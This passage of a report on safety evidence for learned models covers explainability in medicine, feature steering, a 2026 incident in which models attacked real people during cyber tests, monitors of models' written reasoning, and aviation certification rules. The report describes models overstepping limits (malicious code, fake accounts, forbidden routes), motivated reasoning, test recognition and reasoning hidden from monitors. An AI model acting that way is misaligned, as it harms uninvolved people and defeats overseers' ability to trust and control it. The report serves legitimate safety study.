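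Contrary evidence comes from *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), but the study used a mock-up algorithm and included only cases where the advice was correct. When the advice is always correct, anything that persuades clinicians to follow it will improve their accuracy. The same persuasion would lower their accuracy when the advice is wrong, which is the situation a safety case must address.

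### Finding faults without proving their absence

Supporters of explanations can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that an explanation doesn't have to be faithful every time to help find faults. If a heat map of an X-ray highlights the word "portable", engineers can erase the word and run the network again. A changed prediction shows that the network uses the word, even if the map is generally unreliable. Engineers use the map to choose what to test, and the experiment provides the evidence. If the prediction doesn't change, they have lost only a few minutes.

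A clean set of explanations is much weaker evidence that there is no fault. Suppose that a network relies on a shortcut in a share *q* of all cases, and that a reviewer who looks at the explanation of such a case notices the shortcut with probability *s*. A review of *n* randomly chosen cases finds nothing with probability (1 − *qs*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5%, as in the 3/*n* rule, gives:

*q* ≈ 3/(*ns*)

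Suppose a reviewer checks 300 explanations and finds no sign of the shortcut. If the method and the reviewer always catch it, we can be 95% confident that the network uses the shortcut in no more than about 1% of cases. If the reviewer catches only one shortcut in ten, that limit rises to about 10%. If the explanations look the same whatever the network has learned, the review can't detect the shortcut and so sets no limit.

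Developers rarely know *s*, but they could estimate it by training a network with a deliberate shortcut, such as a small mark on every sick patient's X-ray, and counting how many reviewers notice it in the explanations. This would test the explanation method and its readers together, which Jabbour's results suggest is necessary. The estimate may still be too high, because a mark the developers invented is probably easier to spot than a pattern nobody has thought of.

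A proposal for Britain's National Health Service (NHS), *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), shows both good and doubtful uses of explanations. It starts from two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case, but they date from 2013 and don't specify how to document a learned model's reasoning. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposes adding explanations to the existing documents at five stages, from identifying hazards to monitoring the product in use. The NHS has not adopted the proposal, and nobody has tried it in a working hospital.

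Gigiu uses a simulated sepsis warning system as an illustration. SHAP values averaged over many patients suggest that the model relies too heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The team enters this in the hazard log, adds training data and retrains the model. The new SHAP values look better balanced and the LIME explanations match what doctors expect, so the team adds both to the safety case as evidence of validation.

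The first step is sound because the SHAP values raised a suspicion, and recording a hazard that turns out to be imaginary does little harm. The last step uses the same kind of tool to show that the hazard has gone, but a model can have balanced SHAP values and still miss the unusual patients. The team should therefore count how many of these patients the model misses before and after retraining.

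Gigiu calls explanations "corroborative rather than conclusive" and warns that SHAP and LIME can give different results depending on how they sample the data. He recommends that developers report how stable their explanations are and keep each one with the model version it describes. But he also calls explanations "core safety evidence rather than supplementary material", which is hard to reconcile with "corroborative" if a safety case has little else to support a goal.

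Whether an explanation counts as evidence can depend largely on how the goal is worded. Explanations could properly support the goal "the team has investigated every suspicious dependence that its reviews revealed", together with the follow-up experiments, the number of cases reviewed and an estimate of *s*. The goal "the model detects sepsis in patients with unusual symptoms" needs test results from such patients, and explanations can add only a little to those results.

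## Can analysis of a language model's internals support a safety case?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People give these models so many different tasks that tests can cover only a small share. Researchers therefore also look inside the model for the causes of its behaviour. Their experiments resemble those in the umbrella case, except that the researchers edit the network's internal values instead of a camera image.

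### Finding a feature and changing it

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A concept such as sarcasm may be spread over many of them. To recover it, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that rebuilds the activations from a few parts:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *h* is the list of activations and *b* is a constant. Each *d*ᵢ is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and *a*ᵢ is the strength of that feature in the given text. There may be millions of features, but training keeps nearly all their strengths at zero for any one text. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest.

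The name is a guess until researchers test it by "steering" the model, which means replacing *h* with *h* + *c* · *d*ᵢ while the model runs. A positive *c* strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If strengthening the feature makes the model more sarcastic and weakening it makes the model less so, the feature affects its behaviour. Researchers need this test because autoencoders can produce tidy-looking features even from networks with random weights, and the usual summary scores often don't distinguish those networks from trained ones, a problem saliency maps also had.

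### Tracing broad misbehaviour to a "persona"

Researchers outside OpenAI trained its model GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI used steering to investigate this failure. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the model on wrong advice in a single subject, such as health, had the same effect.

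The researchers compared the model's features before and after this training, picked the 1,000 that had strengthened most, and steered the model with them. The feature with the most control over the misbehaviour, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the badly trained models made such answers rarer.

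Weakening the villainous-dialogue feature gives better evidence of what caused the failure than strengthening it does. If weakening the feature reduces the misbehaviour, the feature must have contributed to it in the model that failed. Strengthening the feature enough might make any model sound like a villain, whatever caused the original failure.

The root cause still lies in the training data, and the feature is closer to what Burton calls an insufficiency. OpenAI's researchers also repaired the model by training it for 30 steps on 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave no malicious answers in their test. A developer who made this repair without finding out how the bad examples got into the training set could expect the problem to return in the next model.

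The feature may be most useful as an early warning. It was more active in some models when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, while the behavioural test found nothing until at least 25% were wrong. A developer could monitor the feature during training and investigate whenever it becomes more active. Seeing no increase would be weaker evidence about the model's safety, because the model could misbehave through other features that nobody is monitoring.

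### How much of a computation can researchers trace?

A feature is one step in a computation, and circuit tracing tries to follow all the steps from the prompt to the answer by working out which features strengthen or weaken which others. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, traces a model's answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace shows features for Texas becoming active before those for Austin, and when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

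The method gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation. They needed a few hours to understand one trace for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours for every 50 words, a 500,000-word record of a long task would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of one person's work. Better software has probably reduced the time needed since 2025, but investigators would still have to choose a few moments to trace.

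Part of the loss comes from the autoencoder, since a trace leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this loss by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. They found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as autoencoder features do. This surprised many researchers because the usual view was that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things.

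Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes that view altogether in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) supports part of this, finding that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

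This may let investigators name the parts of a model without first building an autoencoder, but it doesn't make the model a white-box model. If 90% of the neurons in a million-neuron network are readable, 100,000 are still unreadable. Even if every neuron were labeled, a reviewer would face the same difficulty as with the drone trees of 4,201 leaves, on a far larger scale. Readable parts also don't guarantee a single explanation, since Yavuz's rival circuits, each of which could reverse an answer, consisted of individual neurons too.

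### The cybertesting incident of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks. It used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute found that models had acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer, who had no connection with the exercise, to accept it. The institute found no real-world harm.

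Some of the causes lay in the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the test ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some exercises were also faulty because their instructions prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 attempted the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions.

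UK AISI no longer allows internet access in these exercises. Like a guard around an untrusted component, this should prevent a repetition whatever caused the model's behaviour. But people outside the institute give models internet access every day, so the cause matters too. In October, the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls the problem one of alignment, which it defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including staying within the limits it has been given.

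### Replaying the decision

The obvious hypothesis was that Mythos 5 did not realize its targets were real. In its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task, it called them "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. If this mistake caused the attack, clear evidence that the maintainer was a real person should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for UK AISI. During long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced words such as "persona", which wrongly implied a simulation. They then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary,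 with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they gave it the same summaries and asked it direct questions.

Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every one of 25 replays. By the 3/*n* rule, the chance that it would stop under those conditions was below about 12%. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. The explicit order therefore had much more effect than the evidence of harm.

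The investigation can be set out as a list of rival hypotheses, as in a root-cause argument:

| Possible cause | Evidence | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| The summary misdescribed real people as simulated | The attack continued after the researchers corrected the wording | Not needed for the attack |
| Mythos 5 lacked evidence that the maintainer was real | The attack continued with 16 clarifications | Ruled out as a sufficient explanation |
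| Mythos 5 was not capable enough to weigh the evidence | Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid reasons | Unlikely |
| Alignment training carried over to direct questions but less well to long tasks | Its answers and its actions diverged | Plausible, but untested |
| Training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task | Its invalid reasons all supported carrying on | Plausible, with only indirect evidence |

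The invalid reasons come from a catalogue of 15 kinds that the researchers collected from answers about whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited an instruction file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the correct date, 2026, as evidence of a fake environment.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusion depends partly on what would let it complete the task. Their count of invalid reasons is weaker evidence for this than the replays are, because a model that correctly answers "real" will rarely give bad reasons for "simulated". The count therefore partly measures how often each model got the answer wrong. Comparing only the answers that reached the same wrong conclusion would be fairer.

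The gap between answers and actions wasn't unique to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. However, the size of the gap depended on how the question was worded. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only three models clearly showed the gap.

### What stayed unexplained

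To find the root cause, someone would have to change the suspected part of the training and retrain the model. UK AISI lacked the information to do this, but Anthropic had it. Anthropic had already looked for the origin of similar behaviour after four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during other cybersecurity exercises.

In a September 2026 assessment of those incidents, Anthropic reported that it could not identify a single root cause. It found biased reasoning in records of reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise during training. This is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis that training rewarded such reasoning, though an earlier stage of training could have produced it. Adding more exercises designed to improve alignment reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, but, as with the extra images in the HUDD experiments, the improvement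 did not show what had caused the fault.

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internals during one of these earlier incidents. The results "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state warranted. Most of the argument rested on reading the record, asking follow-up questions and replaying the decision with edited evidence. The UK AISI investigation also relied on replays and on the model's answers and written reasoning.

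The September assessment also corrected an earlier diagnosis. In July, Anthropic had described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, on the grounds that the models believed their targets were simulated. It now accepts that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements. Investigators who stopped in July would have recommended fixing the network settings and left the model as it was.

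It is also unclear why newer models behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, usually several times each. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs, which, taken at face value, puts its rate below 1%.

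But the newer Anthropic models also wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently elsewhere. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated.

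### Reasoning that models do not write down

All of these investigators depended on the chain of thought. Järviniemi and colleagues consider it crucial to understanding the incident, but concede that they had no clear way to verify it. It can also mislead automatic monitors. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, they missed Mythos 5's earlier incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Monitors designed to block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably.

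Models may also leave out more of their reasoning in future. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), UK AISI reports that the leading models solve a growing share of hard problems with no visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026), an OpenAI study, finds that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. If better pretraining causes that ability, developers will find that ability hard to avoid, because pretraining is also one of the main ways they make models more capable.

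A safety case might contain the goal "a monitor that reads the model's reasoning will detect dangerous plans". Evidence for that goal from one model would not carry over to its successor, so the developer would need to measure again how much the new model can do without writing out its reasoning. Analysis of the model's internals is an obvious substitute, since unwritten reasoning still has to take place in the activations, but UK AISI concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

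### How much weight do developers put on internal evidence?

Developers already cite internal analysis in system cards, the reports on a model's tests that they publish when they release it. Anthropic's researchers were worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it recognised tests. The model's card (2025) reports that they weakened the features associated with that recognition and reran the tests, and misbehaviour rose moderately in some cases. In a safety case, this experiment would support the claim that test results are a fair guide to behaviour in use, while the behavioural tests would remain the main evidence that the model is safe. A similar experiment on Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5 could help explain why those models attacked so rarely.

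The Mythos 5 card puts less weight on internal analysis. Anthropic based its overall rating on behavioural tests, in which Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview, both earlier models. Researchers also found from the model's internals that when Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions for a user, it was aware that they were transgressive. This warning was relevant, given what happened in July, but it concerned actions that the tests had already revealed and did not show how far the model would go. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

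A risk report is closer to a safety case, because it argues for a conclusion about the danger a model poses. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview assesses whether the model creates a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to serious harm later. It considers six main pathways, including planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of future models, and operating outside the company's control. Internal analysis can cast doubt on such an argument more easily than it can complete it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic's tools had found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in connection with the model's misconduct. A developer can investigate such features when they are found, but failing to find them would mean little unless the developer had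 first tried the search on a deliberately planted tendency, like the marks on the X-rays.

Outsiders also have trouble checking this kind of evidence. An assessor can rerun a behavioural test with ordinary access to a model, but repeating a steering experiment requires the model's weights and usually the developer's autoencoder. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the text of the company's internal report of August 2026. The reviewers belong to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it asked for only minor changes and removed nothing. METR also has a separate, broader agreement to investigate the four earlier incidents, which gives its staff access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the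 incidents.

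## What do certification rules ask for when a decision cannot be traced?

None of the main rules for aircraft, cars and high-risk AI in the European Union requires a white-box model. They accept other evidence, mostly about the training data, the tests and the conditions in which the model operates. Aviation's rules are the most detailed because its software standard depends heavily on tracing, so regulators had to decide what could replace tracing.

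### Where DO-178C stops working

DO-178C is the standard that American and European regulators accept for airborne software. It relies on requirements traceability and on structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests execute. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that neither works on a neural network, because people cannot interpret the weights and so cannot link them to requirements. Cofer (2023) adds that layers, neurons and lines of code cannot be linked to requirements either, because none of them represents a design choice made to meet a particular requirement.

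Structural coverage fails because it is too easy to achieve. Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons, and each one adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A programmer writes this calculation once and puts it in a loop. Processing a single image runs the loop 10,000 times and executes every line. Some totals will be positive and others negative, so the code also takes both branches of the decision. One test can therefore satisfy even the stricter criterion for level A software.

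Engineers therefore lose the warning that unexecuted code gives them in conventional software. The weights that make the car's detector miss half-hidden people are used on every image, so they count as covered after the first test.

DO-178C still works for the step that turns a trained network into flight software. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller one in the aircraft, which can change its outputs slightly. Engineers can trace the flight software to a description of the trained network and test whether the software gives the same results as the network. This shows that the aircraft runs the network the developers trained, but not that the network meets the aircraft's requirements.

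The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) also finds low-level requirements and their verification the most difficult. It says it cannot yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system to contain the model's mistakes, for example with an independent guard.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests going up the right. EASA's guidance adds a second V for the learned part, which makes a W. The work runs roughly as follows:

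1. Engineers write requirements for the "AI/ML constituent", which is the model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. They also define its ODD.
2. They collect and label data, check its quality, and divide it into training, validation and test sets.
3. They train the model and measure its performance.
4. They test the trained model on data it has not seen, including noisy and unusual inputs.
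5. They convert the model for the aircraft's computer, document every change, and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. They test the converted model on that computer, then test the whole constituent against the requirements from step 1.

EASA calls the aim of this process *learning assurance*. The developer must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the constituent meets its requirements and handles new and disturbed inputs. The evidence concerns the data and the model's measured behaviour, whereas under DO-178C it would concern individual design decisions.

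One objective, LM-04, calls for a quantified bound on how well the model generalises to new data. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, shows what such a bound can look like. If a developer tests a finished model on *n* independent images, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2*n* )

With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the added margin is 1.2 percentage points. A model that got 1% of the test images wrong would have a true error rate of at most 2.2%, with 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million images. The formula works for both opaque and readable models, but only if the test images are a random sample of what the aircraft will encounter.

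Developers must therefore also show that their data and tests cover the whole ODD. They could divide each operating condition into intervals and look for combinations with no data. If a landing system has eight conditions, such as distance, height and the angle of the sun, with ten intervals each, there are 100 million combinations. The developers would have to argue that they don't need to test most of them separately.

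EASA also expects developers to document how they produced each version of the model, from the raw data to the deployed network. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that this lets engineers and auditors identify the root causes of anomalies. But the documentation only records how the model was produced, so engineers and auditors would still have to run experiments to find the cause of an anomaly.

### What EASA wants developers to explain

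Issue 02 of the concept paper describes explainability as a key property of any safety-related AI system. Its first seven objectives for the explanations that engineers, authorities and investigators need are, in brief:

| Objective | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each group needs from an explanation |
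| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet these needs, for the whole model or for single outputs |
| EXP-04 | Design the system to give a level of confidence with the model's output |
| EXP-05 | Design it to check that its inputs are within the ODD |
| EXP-06 | Design it to check that its outputs are within the specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Design it to check that the level of confidence is within specified limits |

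Only the first three concern explanations in the ordinary sense, and none of them requires that people can follow the model's decision procedure. EASA's examples of methods under EXP-03 include saliency maps and local approximations, a family that includes LIME. EASA presents these only as illustrations, which is sensible because some saliency maps barely change when researchers replace a network's weights with random numbers. A developer could document such a map and appear to meet EXP-03. However, EASA's definition of explainability includes the word "reliable" to describe the information provided, so an authority could reasonably ask for evidence that the map is faithful.

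Under EXP-02, explanations should help strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias, and show that there is no unintended behaviour. The last aim is the most ambitious, because explanations are much better at revealing faults than at ruling them out.

The other four objectives concern monitoring during operation. These checks are useful when something has obviously changed, such as a dirty lens or weather outside the ODD, but all of them could miss the umbrella case. The wet street was inside the car's ODD, and a list of objects without a pedestrian is a normal output. The detector's score of 0.2 for "pedestrian" might even have counted as fairly high confidence that nobody was there. EXP-05 requires a check on the distribution of the inputs as well as their range, but this would help only if the developer monitored how much of a person is hidden.

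EASA admits that the W-shaped process may not make the inner design of a complex model, such as a neural network, sufficiently transparent. If the design remains too opaque, the developer may have to reduce the remaining risk by other means.

EASA also limits what such models may do. At first, it will not accept supervised learning, in which the model learns from labelled examples, at assurance levels A or B. The highest level allowed is C, which covers failures that might, for instance, significantly increase the crew's workload but would not be expected to destroy the aircraft. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is level D. Aviation rules sometimes let a component have a lower level because another part of the system would contain its failure, but EASA does not allow this for items inside an AI/ML constituent.

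In a statement to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA calls the limit on criticality a deliberate boundary. The limit is easy to defend because testing alone cannot establish the failure rates that level A requires. It also means that regulators have not yet decided what evidence would be enough for functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

### The operational domain as a "proxy"

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about its opening chapters, the new issue describes the operational domain (the conditions for the whole system) and the ODD (the conditions for its AI part) together as a "proxy" for traceability. Developers who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least show that it occurred under conditions for which they designed and tested the model.

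The operational design domain (ODD) is a weak substitute for a trace. Investigators could use it to establish that the car missed the person under the umbrella in conditions it was supposed to handle, so the manufacturer could not blame unsuitable weather. They would still not know why the car missed the person, or which other people it might miss. The ODD is more useful before an accident, because it sets the boundary for tests and helps reviewers find situations with no data.

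Developers also have little guidance on how to make the links that the proxy depends on. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, identifies this as a key remaining challenge in using EASA's framework. Developers have to define the system's operational domain, derive the constituent's ODD from it, and then define the neural networks inside the constituent, keeping each traceable to the others. Without these links, a condition such as heavy rain could appear in the system's documents but never reach the team that collects the images.

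Proposed Issue 03 also covers symbolic AI, in which a program draws conclusions from facts and rules that people have written down. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA distinguishes it from a conventional program whose rules are all in the code and fully traceable. Although anyone can read the rules in symbolic AI, a reasoning engine combines them in ways that nobody has listed in advance, so EASA proposes a separate form of assurance for it.

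This distinction is reasonable. A knowledge base of 5,000 rules can be readable line by line and still produce a surprising conclusion, as can a decision tree with thousands of branches. But a symbolic system can at least record which rules it used, so investigators should be able to get a complete decision trace. Issue 02 already noted that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based methods.

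The proposal would also slightly relax the earlier policy on assurance levels. If a developer shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the required level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. EASA would then be accepting evidence of benefit in place of some evidence about the design, as London would for medicine.

### Rules and standards still in draft

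A concept paper is guidance, so EASA is also writing formal rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them as a team. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and generative AI.

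The public comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is supposed to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation, so manufacturers do not yet have final rules for any of them.

Industry is writing a technical standard in parallel, with regulators taking part. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that publish aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. If regulators recognise the standard, it could play the same role for machine learning that DO-178C plays for conventional software.

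The draft that the committee presented in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only supervised learning done before deployment, and developers may not use it for anything above level C. The committee calls its approach performance-based and treats safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A developer would decide how many errors of each kind are tolerable and show that the model makes no more than that.

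This works if the thresholds cover the right errors. Missing half-hidden people hardly affects a detector's overall miss rate, so somebody has to think of them and set a separate threshold for them.

Publication of ED-324 has slipped from June 2026, the committee's target in August 2025, to 31 December 2026. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which gives the December date, still lists ED-324 as a draft and schedules a document of worked use cases for mid-2027.

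The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has a more basic objection. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. In meetings with industry, it has listed six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence:

- precision, or how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones in the data;
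- behaviour, both inside the ODD and outside it;
- expected error when the model makes predictions;
- confidence in the output, expressed statistically;
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when an input changes slightly;
- completeness of the data across the valid range of inputs.

A developer can measure all six without knowing what any neuron does. But Bezzecchi and colleagues also say that the FAA's 2024 roadmap will require developers to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. These positions are compatible if "traceable" means that each requirement on the model's behaviour has evidence to support it. Requirements would then be linked directly to test results, without links through the design.

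The FAA has also sponsored a report by Paul, Prince and colleagues on a method closer to a safety case. It uses the Overarching Properties, three general claims that a developer has to support for any system: the intended behaviour is defined correctly, the system behaves that way in foreseeable conditions, and anything in the system beyond that definition is harmless. The third property has a similar purpose to the search for orphaned code. Nobody can identify the orphaned part of a network, so the argument has to cover everything the network might do beyond its intended behaviour.

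### The Collins cruise-level network

The FAA and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft electronics maker, have agreed on how to certify one neural network, which recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins already had a conventional algorithm for this, but it needed a lot of computation, and a compact network could do the same job with less.

Collins chose the function because a mistake would do little harm. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the network has assurance level D. Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the goal was to test the certification process (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The company worked with the FAA for more than a year.

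In place of a trace from requirements to weights, Collins gave the FAA three kinds of information:

| Subject | What Collins described |
|---|---|
| Design and use | The network's architecture, its intended function and its ODD |
| Training | The datasets, how the company collected and selected them, and the training tools and settings |
| Performance | Test results showing that the trained network meets its requirements for accuracy and reliability |

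The FAA recorded the agreed method in an issue paper, a document it uses to settle new certification questions case by case. It did not relax the requirements even though the network was only one part of a larger software product. Ford also emphasised that the network does not learn in flight. Once Collins has trained and verified it, the same input always gives the same output, so the test results apply to the exact network that flies.

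Both published accounts rely on people at Collins, since Cofer works there too. They give low risk as the reason for the choice and do not say whether a small, fixed set of inputs made the agreement possible. Such a set would have made the testing easier. If the recommendation depended on five quantities, such as the aircraft's weight, the wind and the air temperature, and engineers tested 40 values of each, there would be about 102 million combinations. At 100 per second, a computer could compare the network with the old algorithm on all of them in about 12 days.

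Some inputs would fall between the tested values, but the engineers could put a limit on the error there too:

largest disagreement anywhere ≤ largest disagreement at a tested point + the most by which the two outputs can drift apart between points

They could calculate the last term if they knew how steeply each output can change, which is close to what the FAA means by sensitivity. This kind of search cannot be done on a camera image with 150,000 input values.

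The old algorithm may have helped even more than having few inputs. It can supply the expected answer for any flight, as a trusted reference model does when engineers calculate a maximum deviation. Under two EASA objectives, the developer of a network that approximates a slower, more detailed model must record how accurate the original is and deal with the extra uncertainty from the approximation. Nobody has a slower but reliable program for recognising pedestrians, so detector developers have to rely on human labels, which can be wrong in the same way as the training data.

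The agreement therefore shows that a regulator can accept a network whose weights trace to nothing when the function is simple and its failure would be minor. It is much weaker evidence that the same method would work for a camera system at level C, and it does not address levels A and B.

### Road vehicles, industrial machines and the AI Act

Outside aviation, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024 on functional safety and AI, comes closest to rewarding readability. It sorts AI technologies into three classes according to whether developers can still use existing safety standards. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations, not part of the document:

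| Class | Use of existing safety standards | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Developers can follow them | A small decision tree that engineers can review in full |
| II | Developers cannot follow them completely, but can identify additional methods to fill the gaps | An object detector with extensive tests and a monitor |
| III | Developers cannot follow them, and know of no methods that would fill the gaps | A large language model in direct control of a machine |

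A readable model has an advantage under this scheme because engineers can inspect it with familiar methods. But class II explicitly allows opaque models, and the scheme is set out in a technical report, which gives guidance and imposes no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn the guidance into requirements.

For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to supplement ISO 26262. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage its data throughout its life, and write an assurance argument, which is a safety case for the vehicle's AI. They may use neural networks if the argument and its evidence are good enough. This is flexible, but much depends on the reviewer, who has to recognise a weak argument even when it is long and well organised.

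The EU's AI Act sets broader legal requirements for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires a system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. These organisations must also receive instructions covering the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

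Neither article requires a readable decision procedure. A log of inputs and outputs could satisfy much of Article 12 without showing why the system made a decision. Under Article 13, a hospital might be able to interpret a risk score properly if it knew how often patients with that score fall ill, even if nobody could explain how the network calculated it. The words "where applicable" also allow for systems that cannot explain their outputs.

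The Act as adopted in 2024 would apply these articles from August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. For aircraft and cars, the requirements instead reach manufacturers through each industry's own rules. Article 108 provides for this in aviation, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the chapter of the Act that contains Articles 12 and 13.

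### Turning a learned model into ordinary software

A white-box model would still have some practical advantages. Engineers could meet EXP-03 by showing the authority the model itself, without having to prove that a separate explanation is faithful. For a small tree, they could also calculate the FAA's sensitivity exactly by checking how the output changes at each threshold.

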